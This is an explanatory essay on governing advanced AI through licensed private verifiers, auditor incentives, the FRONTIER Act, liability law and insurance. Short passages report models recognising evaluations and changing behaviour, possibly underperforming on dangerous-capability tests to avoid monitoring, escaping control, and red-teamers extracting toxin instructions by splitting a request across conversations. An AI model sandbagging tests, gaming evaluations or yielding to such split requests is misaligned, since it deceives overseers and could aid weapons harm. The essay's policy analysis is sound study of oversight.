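The main example is the risk that an advanced model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and the government has already appointed an expert group to license red-teaming firms, which attack models to find their weaknesses. To get a licence, a firm must show that when it approves a model, there is good reason to be highly confident that the model can resist the best available attempts to make it help with such weapons.

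The developer hires one of these firms. The firm's testers find that they can get the model to give instructions for producing a toxin by spreading the request over several conversations. The developer strengthens its safeguards, the firm tests the model again, and the model goes on sale. Later, the government's experts attack some of the models the firm has approved. If the attacks easily succeed, the firm may lose its licence, and its clients will need another regulator.

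This gives a developer a strong reason to fix the weakness, because all the revenue from the release depends on passing. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests enforcing such a rule through buyers. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, and businesses that bought unregistered models would face penalties. The government could quickly cut off a model's sales by suspending its registration.

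A single private regulator could hold licences in several countries. A developer could then enter all those markets under one set of tests, even if the countries had different goals. Hadfield and Clark see this as more realistic than getting governments to agree on a global standard.

### Why auditors may be lenient

The scheme works only if the government can tell when a private regulator has done a poor job. Otherwise the licence no longer guarantees quality, and the easiest way to attract clients is to approve their models. Hadfield and Clark cite two precedents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the American aviation authority relied heavily on the company to certify its own systems and lacked the money to supervise it properly.

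The temptation depends on how much business the auditor already has. Suppose it has *N* clients paying equal fees and could win one more by being lenient. If the government would detect this with probability *d* and revoke its licence, leniency leaves the auditor with (1 − *d*)(*N* + 1) fees on average, compared with *N* if it stays strict. Strictness pays when

*d* > 1/(*N* + 1)

An auditor with nine clients will stay strict if the chance of detection is above 10%, but an auditor with only one client will do so only if the chance is above 50%.

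This is a serious problem for the most advanced AI because few companies develop it. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for developers to switch regulators, but these measures don't increase the number of clients.

Proponents' main reply to the danger of capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee, is that private regulators would be easier to supervise than the companies. A government might have to watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Private regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. The argument that there would be fewer organizations to watch is persuasive for AI used in hiring or banking, where there are many companies, but much weaker for the most advanced models,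 where there might be as many regulators as developers.

### Which payments keep auditors vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how a government could pay auditors to do good work when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones. The model adds auditors to the race game that Han and colleagues developed earlier.

The auditor moves first. It can invest in strong methods, which detect an unsafe company 60% of the time but leave the auditor with a loss of 1, or do a cheap audit, which detects nothing but lets the auditor break even. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has and then decides whether to be safe. Unsafe companies develop AI 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60% risk of disaster. If the auditor catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the safe speed.

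At these settings, a strong auditor makes safety worthwhile. A company with an unsafe rival gets 39 from being safe and about 25 from being unsafe, ignoring its small earnings along the way. Under a weak auditor, it gets −1 from being safe and 30 from being unsafe.

The researchers compared two ways for a government to pay auditors. With what they call adversarial incentives, auditors receive a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. With vigilant incentives, auditors receive a payment for every company they oversee but must return it if they miss unsafe behaviour that the government later discovers. For a payment of 1.2, their formulas give the auditor these average profits:

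| How companies behave | Bounty, strong auditor | Bounty, weak auditor | Vigilant, strong auditor | Vigilant, weak auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a strong auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most important because it describes companies that adapt to their auditor. A strong auditor makes these companies safe, so it has nobody to catch and collects no bounties. It would earn more by cutting back its work, but the companies would then become unsafe again. Vigilant incentives avoid this problem by paying for deterrence, so a strong auditor keeps its payment when companies behave well and a weak one loses its payment when they don't.

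When companies adapt in this way, vigilant incentives make strong methods worthwhile if the payment *g* satisfies

*g* > (*r*<sub>*l*</sub> − *r*<sub>*h*</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>*l*</sub>²)

Here *r*<sub>*l*</sub> and *r*<sub>*h*</sub> are the profits of weak and strong auditors before the payment, and *p*<sub>*l*</sub> is the weak auditor's chance of detecting an unsafe company. With the values above, the payment must exceed 1. If weak auditors caught half of unsafe companies, they would be more likely to keep the money, so the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

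Bova, Di Stefano and Han then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, auditors didn't invest in strong methods, and companies behaved as they would have without auditing. With vigilant incentives, many auditors invested and companies became safer. The improvement was incomplete because weak auditors earned more than strong ones (1.2 against 0.2 in the table) when companies became safe regardless of their auditor. Auditing then deteriorated, and unsafe behaviour could return. The benefits were also smaller with only 10 AI companies, which is closer to the situation in advanced AI.

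A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate reduced risk more than the private auditors did. The researchers still favour private auditors when the level of risk is uncertain, because a government regulator would slow companies down even when the risk was low. But their basic measure of welfare counts only the companies' payoffs. When they added large harms to outsiders, equal to about 20% of the benefit of getting new AI quickly, excessive regulation was no longer an important concern. For catastrophic risks, their model therefore gives much less reason to prefer private auditors.

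Vigilant incentives also depend on the government finding out what the auditor missed. Incident reports can reveal common failures, such as a model leaking customers' data. But the first proof that an auditor missed a rare catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself, and taking back the auditor's payment would then achieve very little.

### Laws and bills in the United States

American lawmakers have begun to adopt the idea, and usually call the private regulators independent verification organisations. Connecticut chose a pilot and Virginia chose a study. Virginia's law, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly), required the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether such organisations could assess AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The commission also had to consider whether anyone can measure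 the risks well enough. The act doesn't license any verifiers or require developers to hire one.

Illinois has gone further with an audit law, SB 315. A federal bill could override it, along with similar safety laws in California and New York.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits by verification organisations supervised by the Department of Commerce, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would also have blocked state laws on AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

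The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the various bills could be combined in time for a vote in December.

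The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three levels of duties. Each level also carries the duties of those above it in this table:

| Developer | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
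| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows the plan |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough |

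An auditor might find in the yearly audit that a developer had followed its plan perfectly, even though a verifier's continuous assessment had found the plan too weak. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development or use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and up to 90 days under a renewable final order. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation.

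The licensing rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resemble vigilant incentives. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

The bill would also require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry, and a federal watchdog would report on the market every year. But verifiers would still depend on their clients for income, and they would have few clients to compete for because the bill requires continuous verification only for very large developers.

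Its definition of harm is narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The definition would exclude a chatbot that harms thousands of people in separate conversations, or a model that invents claims in sales pitches.

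The bill's standard for adequate protection has another weakness. It accepts a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This counts harm to outsiders, but a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm would meet the standard even if another $1 billion of safeguards would prevent most of that harm. A better test would compare the cost of each additional precaution with the harm it prevents.

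Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. The version that Politico published in October 2026 did not require evaluators to have a licence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. Without licences, a government would lose its main way of punishing a lenient evaluator. Critics also have good reason to worry about capture when a regulated company helps write the rules for its own evaluators.

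### Voluntary certification and legal protection

Some certification schemes are voluntary and offer developers who pass some protection from lawsuits. This might be a defence against claims for injury or property damage, or a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The lower expected liability can attract developers even when customers don't care about the certificate, but developers who expect to fail can stay out.

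The protection can also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer expects to cause $50 million of harm to outsiders and would have to pay for all of it. A precaution that costs $15 million and halves the harm is worth taking, because it saves $25 million in claims. If a certificate blocks 80% of claims, the same precaution saves only $5 million, and the developer will skip it unless the certifier requires it. The outsiders can also no longer recover most of their losses.

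Legal protection for certified developers can be justified because a good certifier can require precautions before anyone is hurt, while a court acts only afterward. If lawmakers refuse to make audits compulsory, protection may also be the only reward they can offer for being audited. Offering it makes sense if the certifier's standards demand at least as much care as the threat of lawsuits does. A lenient certifier with the power to grant immunity would be worse than no certifier, because it would remove that threat without requiring equal care.

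A mandatory audit doesn't need this reward, because a developer can't lawfully refuse it. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws. Victims should therefore still be able to bring most ordinary lawsuits, even if the developer had been audited. Insurers can also act as private regulators by setting conditions for cover.

### What an outside evaluator can establish

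The non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has already done work similar to a verifier's. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research was very low. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It also published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. An evaluator without legal powers can therefore get a company to improve its case, at least when the company is willing to cooperate.

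Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its review of the misalignment section, published in October 2026, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. But METR thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

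METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer or rival who relied on the published version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement that verifiers see unredacted records.

METR couldn't establish that the models were aligned. It agreed that the risk was low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and developers are working to increase them, so the conclusion will hold only for a limited time. A certificate that recorded only "low" would omit the reason for the rating, which is the most important part of the finding.

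The uncertainty arises partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that some of Anthropic's models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. The company also warned that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to avoid closer monitoring. If models do this, a reassuring answer or a failed task is weak evidence of safety, even with a more independent tester.

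Supporters of verification reply that requiring audits will create a market for better tests. Hadfield and Clark would start with a broad principle and have experts make it more specific as knowledge improves. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the verification model, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing any single testing method into law. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if technical progress made its methods obsolete. These are good reasons to keep the rules flexible and fund research, but today's verifiers would still lack a reliable test for misalignment.

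Auditors can already check whether a company follows its own rules. The August risk report disclosed that, from May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats. An auditor with access to the company's logs could have found the lapse without any advance in alignment research. Yearly audits might therefore prevent this kind of lapse well before anyone can certify that a model is aligned.

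The FRONTIER Act is less clear about what should happen after a verdict like METR's. A verifier could recommend better monitoring, but the Secretary of Commerce couldn't restrict a low-risk model, because that power applies only to imminent catastrophic risks. Fathom wants Congress to let the government push companies to fix known weaknesses earlier. Another proposal would place evaluators inside AI companies as part of a pacing agreement, under which developers advance capabilities no faster than safeguards.

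## Liability and insurance

Auditors try to find faults before a model hurts anyone, while liability law makes the developer pay for harm afterwards. Liability can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. A developer that had to compensate strangers for all the harm its models caused them would have as much reason to protect strangers as to protect its own customers.

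### How liability makes a firm careful

In economists' standard model of accidents, a firm can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. If it spends *x*, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), and the accident does harm *H*. The expected cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

The best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. Beyond that level, an extra dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

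Without liability, a firm that harms only strangers pays for any care it takes but not for the harm, so it spends nothing on care. Strict liability makes the firm pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The firm's costs then equal society's, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Negligence makes the firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require the best level, the firm chooses that level too, because it is the cheapest way to avoid paying for harm.

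Suppose a developer is deciding how thoroughly to test an agent that could cause a $100 million accident, and courts require basic testing:

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Firm's cost, strict liability | Firm's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Basic | $2 million | 5% | $5 million | $7 million | $2 million |
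| Exhaustive | $6 million | 3% | $3 million | $9 million | $6 million |

The developer chooses basic testing under both rules, but the rules can lead it to different decisions about whether to release the agent. If the agent would earn $5 million before the costs of testing and harm, the developer makes $3 million under negligence and releases it. Under strict liability it would lose $2 million, so it doesn't. Unless customers gain a lot more than they pay, strict liability gives the better result, because the release would create $5 million of value at a cost of $7 million in testing and harm. Economists distinguish care, meaning how cautiously a firm does something, from activity, meaning how much of it the firm does. Under negligence, firms may take the right amount of care but still do too much of a dangerous activity.

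Negligence also relies on courts knowing the best level of care. In practice, as Trout points out, they mostly compare a firm with the usual practice in its industry. If no developer tested its agents, a court might not find a developer negligent for skipping tests, and that developer would then owe no damages.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, raises a related problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024). To prove negligence, victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and under current American law "don't build the system" doesn't count as one. When researchers don't know how to make a model reliably aligned, a victim's lawyer will struggle to say what the developer should have done.

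Weil therefore wants strict liability for some AI harms. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. Courts could extend that doctrine to AI if convinced of the danger, or state legislatures could require them to.

Mark Geistfeld, another legal scholar, objects that strict liability could cost people more than it is worth. In an abstract published by LexBlog, Geistfeld notes that many victims already have health or other insurance that covers their injuries. Companies pass on the cost of their own liability insurance through higher prices, so insured customers pay twice for the same protection. If strict liability applied to every business, this extra cost could exceed the benefit of fewer accidents. The objection is reasonable for everyday injuries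 but weaker for catastrophes, because existing policies almost always exclude losses from events such as the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves little coverage to duplicate.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm can lose

The model assumes that the firm can pay. A firm that can't pay in full for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, and liability gives it too little reason to be careful.

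Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society an expected $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), so it is well worth taking. But a developer with only $30 billion to lose can pay no more than that before going bankrupt, so the precaution saves the developer only $150 million a year (0.5% of $30 billion). The developer therefore declines the precaution, even under strict liability and with a court that works perfectly.

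The developer has even less reason to limit the damage. A different precaution might leave the chance of catastrophe at 1% but halve the harm to $50 billion. This would also save society $500 million a year, but it would save the developer nothing because the developer would go bankrupt either way.

However, bankruptcy also partly subsidises care, because a firm can't lose money in a later lawsuit if it has already spent that money on care. In the example, spending $200 million leaves the developer with $29.8 billion to lose instead of $30 billion, which increases its savings from the precaution by only $1 million. The subsidy is always this small for rare catastrophes.

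Studies of environmental accidents have found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care, according to Trout. Trout examined whether AI developers were judgment-proof by considering a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid it. The smaller start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, while Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money.

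The leading start-ups are now much richer. Anthropic's share offering could be the largest ever, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Greater wealth improves developers' incentives to take precautions, and one with more than $40 billion to lose would adopt the precaution in the example. But the improvement lasts only if a company's wealth grows faster than the damage its models could do.

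### What insurance can add

An insurer can restore the incentive if it covers the whole loss and charges according to the risk. Without the precaution, cover for the $100 billion catastrophe would cost at least $1 billion a year, which is the expected loss. With the precaution, it would cost at least $500 million. The developer would then spend $200 million on the precaution to save $500 million in premiums.

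No developer would buy this policy voluntarily, because it would cost at least $1 billion a year and the developer's own expected loss is only 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million. A government would have to require it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a commentary by legal scholars on a Californian policy report, explains that such a requirement also needs liability rules to support it. A liability insurer pays only what its client owes, so if the law doesn't make developers compensate their victims, premiums won't reflect the victims' losses.

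The policy also has to be very large. Suppose the insurer pays the first part of the loss, up to a limit *L*, and the developer then pays until its own *A* dollars run out. If the premium tracks the risk, a precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δ*p* saves the developer

Δ*p* × (*A* + *L*)

as long as the harm is at least *A* + *L*. For the developer with $30 billion to lose, the yearly savings are:

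| Policy limit | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it pay $200 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $150 million | No |
| $50 million | $150.25 million | No |
| $2 billion | $160 million | No |
| $10 billion | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $70 billion | $500 million | Yes |

A $50 million policy makes almost no difference, because the largest discount the insurer could offer for the precaution is 0.5% of $50 million, or $250,000 a year, towards its $200 million cost.

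Insurance can also make a firm less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion but charged $1 billion whatever the developer did, the precaution would save the developer nothing, compared with $150 million without insurance.

Insurance can also discourage precautions against harms the developer could afford to pay for. Suppose a $3 million precaution would halve a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. An uninsured developer would take the precaution because it reduces expected losses by $5 million. A fully insured developer with a fixed premium would skip it because the insurer bears the loss. The insurer can correct this with a deductible, the part of the loss the client still pays, but in this example it would have to exceed $600 million. Insurers can also set premiums according to the client's behaviour, inspect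 the client, refuse to pay for reckless conduct, or make audits a condition of cover.

### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

Trout offers a two-step test for whether buying insurance will reduce harm despite moral hazard. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain from policies that increase demand for AI insurance, although Trout did the research before joining it.

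Insurance can make companies more careful only if they take too little care without it. If liability and the market already make them careful enough, insurance can only do harm, through moral hazard. Trout finds that developers take roughly enough care over ordinary product faults, which drive customers away, but far too little over catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout attributes this to research spillovers, the race for market share, and psychology. Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company most willing to race is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

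Judgment-proofness matters less in this argument than might be expected, because the largest developers already have so much to lose that an insurance policy of realistic size adds little, as the table above shows. Trout expects insurers to help mainly by noticing risks that developers overlook and paying for research that no single developer has enough reason to fund.

The second question is whether insurers will work hard enough to overcome moral hazard. They tend to when they have a few large clients, because inspecting one big client costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Insurance appears to have made firms more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it has sometimes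 made them more careless about small, frequent pollution.

Insurers can also protect their clients from lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. An insurer saves as much by helping a client hide evidence of negligence as by helping it avoid an accident, and hiding the evidence may cost less. Strict liability makes this harder, since plaintiffs don't have to prove negligence. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry might resist better safety standards, because more of its clients would count as negligent if the usual level of care rose.

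Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) draws its best precedent from nuclear power. American nuclear insurers inspect plants and base premiums partly on what their engineers find. In the 1970s, with very little data, they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor. This turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

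The comparison with nuclear power makes AI insurance look more promising than it is. Nuclear engineers largely agree on what a safe reactor looks like, but AI researchers don't agree on how to recognise an aligned model. Nuclear plants also have a powerful public regulator, so it is hard to know how much of their safety record is due to insurers.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout thinks that developers will buy too little catastrophic cover unless the law requires it, and compares two ways of writing such a law:

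| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must buy cover** | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| **Harms covered** | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
| **Minimum cover** | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| **Exclusions** | Insurers can write many | Insurers can't exclude risks such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
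| **Who may provide it** | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | An independent insurer with a high financial rating |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve very little. Insurers entering a new market usually sell small policies cheaply to win customers, then learn the risk from the claims that follow. That works for errors such as an AI inventing a refund policy, but not for a disaster that may happen only once. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few clients can't wait for claims, so it has to study how a disaster might happen and demand precautions in advance.

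The ban on subsidiaries matters because large companies often insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own that covers only them. A captive moves money from one part of the company to another. Nobody independent assesses the risk, and nobody coordinates safety research across the industry.

The main obstacle is supply. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the limit. Trout expects nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million. The proposed solution is a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers would insure one another, so they would have a reason to watch each other, because an accident at one would cost the others money. American nuclear operators own a mutual of this kind. If developers refused to form one, the government could force insurers to provide the cover through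 a joint pool, probably at a higher price.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Dattani works for the same company as Trout, so this is not an independent endorsement.

The $2 billion minimum is both the proposal's most practical feature and its main weakness. It is far more coverage than developers can buy today, but in the earlier example it raises the developer's savings from the precaution only from $150 million to $160 million. Most of the benefit would have to come from the mutual's rules, inspections and research, because its prices would change little. With that limit, the mutual would also pay the same $2 billion for a $5 billion disaster as for a $500 billion one, so its managers would have strong financial reasons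 to prevent disasters but none to make the largest ones smaller.

Trout replies that precautions against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of larger ones. This is plausible where both have the same cause, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, but less so where the causes differ. A mutual would have no financial reason to check whether they do.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

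In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, think that AI insurers will do little for safety because cyber insurers did little for security. They recount that the American government convened experts in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward companies that used them, as fire insurers reward sprinklers.

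The market grew, but this didn't happen. Companies hid most incidents, so insurers had poor data. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data misleading, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Most insurers judged a client's security with a long questionnaire, on which a company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. Insurers that asked for more thorough inspections risked losing clients to less demanding competitors.

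Most insurers set premiums by a client's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept the causes of an incident out of the record so that victims couldn't use them in court. This made claims cheaper but prevented insurers from learning which defences had failed.

Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) makes an exception for harms like car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers should be able to price coverage for self-driving cars well. For chatbots and agents, they expect insurers to have the same problems as in cyber insurance, but worse, because experts disagree even more about which precautions work. They want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers.

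Trout accepts much of this history but draws a different conclusion. Cyber insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and now agree on a few basic defences to require. AI insurers could go further by attacking a client's model themselves, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Trout argues that even crude premiums would help. Because they rise with the size of a developer's business, they would discourage it from deploying risky systems too widely, even if they did not make it take more care.

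Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of two major worldwide attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums. That shows they could price the risk of their clients as a group, but not that the clients became any safer, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff dispute.

Crude premiums would slow a developer down if they were large. But a premium based on revenue discourages a careful developer's sales as much as a careless one's, and at today's policy limits it would be too small to discourage either. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case about the current insurance market. Trout's case depends on a mutual insurer that doesn't exist yet, with a few large clients, inspectors who understand AI, and no competitors with less demanding questionnaires.

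### The market in 2026

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, because a general policy might turn out to pay for an accident involving AI even though nobody considered AI when setting the price. More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is still silent, according to figures from the broker Aon in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried in October 2026.

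Insurers are now closing this gap. Since January 2026, they have been able to use three standard exclusions for generative AI written by Verisk, a company whose policy forms much of the American industry uses. The National Law Review describes what each removes from a business's general liability policy:

- The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes harms such as defamation).
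- A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury.
- A third removes bodily injury and property damage caused by the business's products or completed work.

By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and large insurers such as AIG say they adopt the standard forms automatically. Even so, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned leading insurers that exclusions would be a step backwards, and says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

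A business that loses its cover because of these exclusions has more reason to choose a reliable model and supervise it. But if the business can't afford to pay for an accident, the exclusions mainly hurt the victims.

Some insurers sell policies made for AI, but the limits are low. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, says the leading developers would be willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy from January 2027 for AI agents that exceed their authority, leak data or give unsafe answers.

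Buyers of these policies have to read the definitions carefully. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose behaviour the buyer can't explain. Since nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers, an insurer could try to apply the second kind of exclusion to nearly any claim involving one.

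Insurers keep limits low partly because their clients could all have accidents at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a $10 million limit, and each client has a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If accidents are independent, it will rarely pay more than $200 million in a year. If every client uses the same model, and either all fail together or none do, the expected payout is still $100 million, but each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $10 billion.

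Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the model's provider. This would keep insurers solvent, but a business could then insure against its own mistakes in using a model and not against a fault the developer built into it, so these policies would put little pressure on developers to improve alignment.

Before offering one of the new policies, an insurer often runs the system through simulated tasks to estimate how often it will make mistakes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to go further and make certification against a safety standard a minimum requirement for cover. Customers can then take even a small policy as a sign that someone with money at stake has examined the system. This sign applies only to errors that the tests can find and the insurer would pay for.

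Some policymakers want more AI insurance for reasons other than safety. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes ways to develop an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. Better cover could reassure cautious businesses enough to use AI, but more use also means more accidents unless each use becomes safer.

In the documents for its share offering, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, may lack the capacity or expertise to provide cover on the scale a catastrophe would require, the National Law Review reports. The company also said it might not be able to get cover for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

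Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to mention every risk they can think of, so the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because it is consistent with what insurers say about their own limits. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. An indemnity can move responsibility towards the company best able to fix the model, but it is worth only as much as that company can pay.

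### Paying for near misses

If nobody can insure against a catastrophe or collect damages after it, the developer has to pay for the risk beforehand. Weil proposes doing this through punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation. When a developer causes a small accident that could have been a disaster, it would pay for both the harm it did and the risk it took.

Suppose a developer's methods create a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million accident and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe that would leave nobody able to collect. The catastrophe's expected harm is $50 million a year. For the developer to bear this cost through the smaller accidents, which happen once in ten years on average, each would have to carry punitive damages of

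$50 million / 0.1 = $500 million

The developer would then expect to pay $51 million a year, which equals the full expected harm of both risks.

A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train a model to behave well wherever victims could sue but do nothing about how the model behaves inside the company. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

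American law would have to change a great deal. Courts now reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that never happened. The punitive award in the example is 50 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

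The calculation also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $50 million, and if it were 1%, the right award would be $5 billion. A jury would hear experts defend all three estimates. An award of zero is almost certainly too low, but this uncertainty would make awards too unpredictable for developers and insurers to plan around.

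Some catastrophes may also give no warning. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. For example, if a model behaved perfectly until it was capable of escaping control, there would be no smaller accidents for courts to rule on beforehand.

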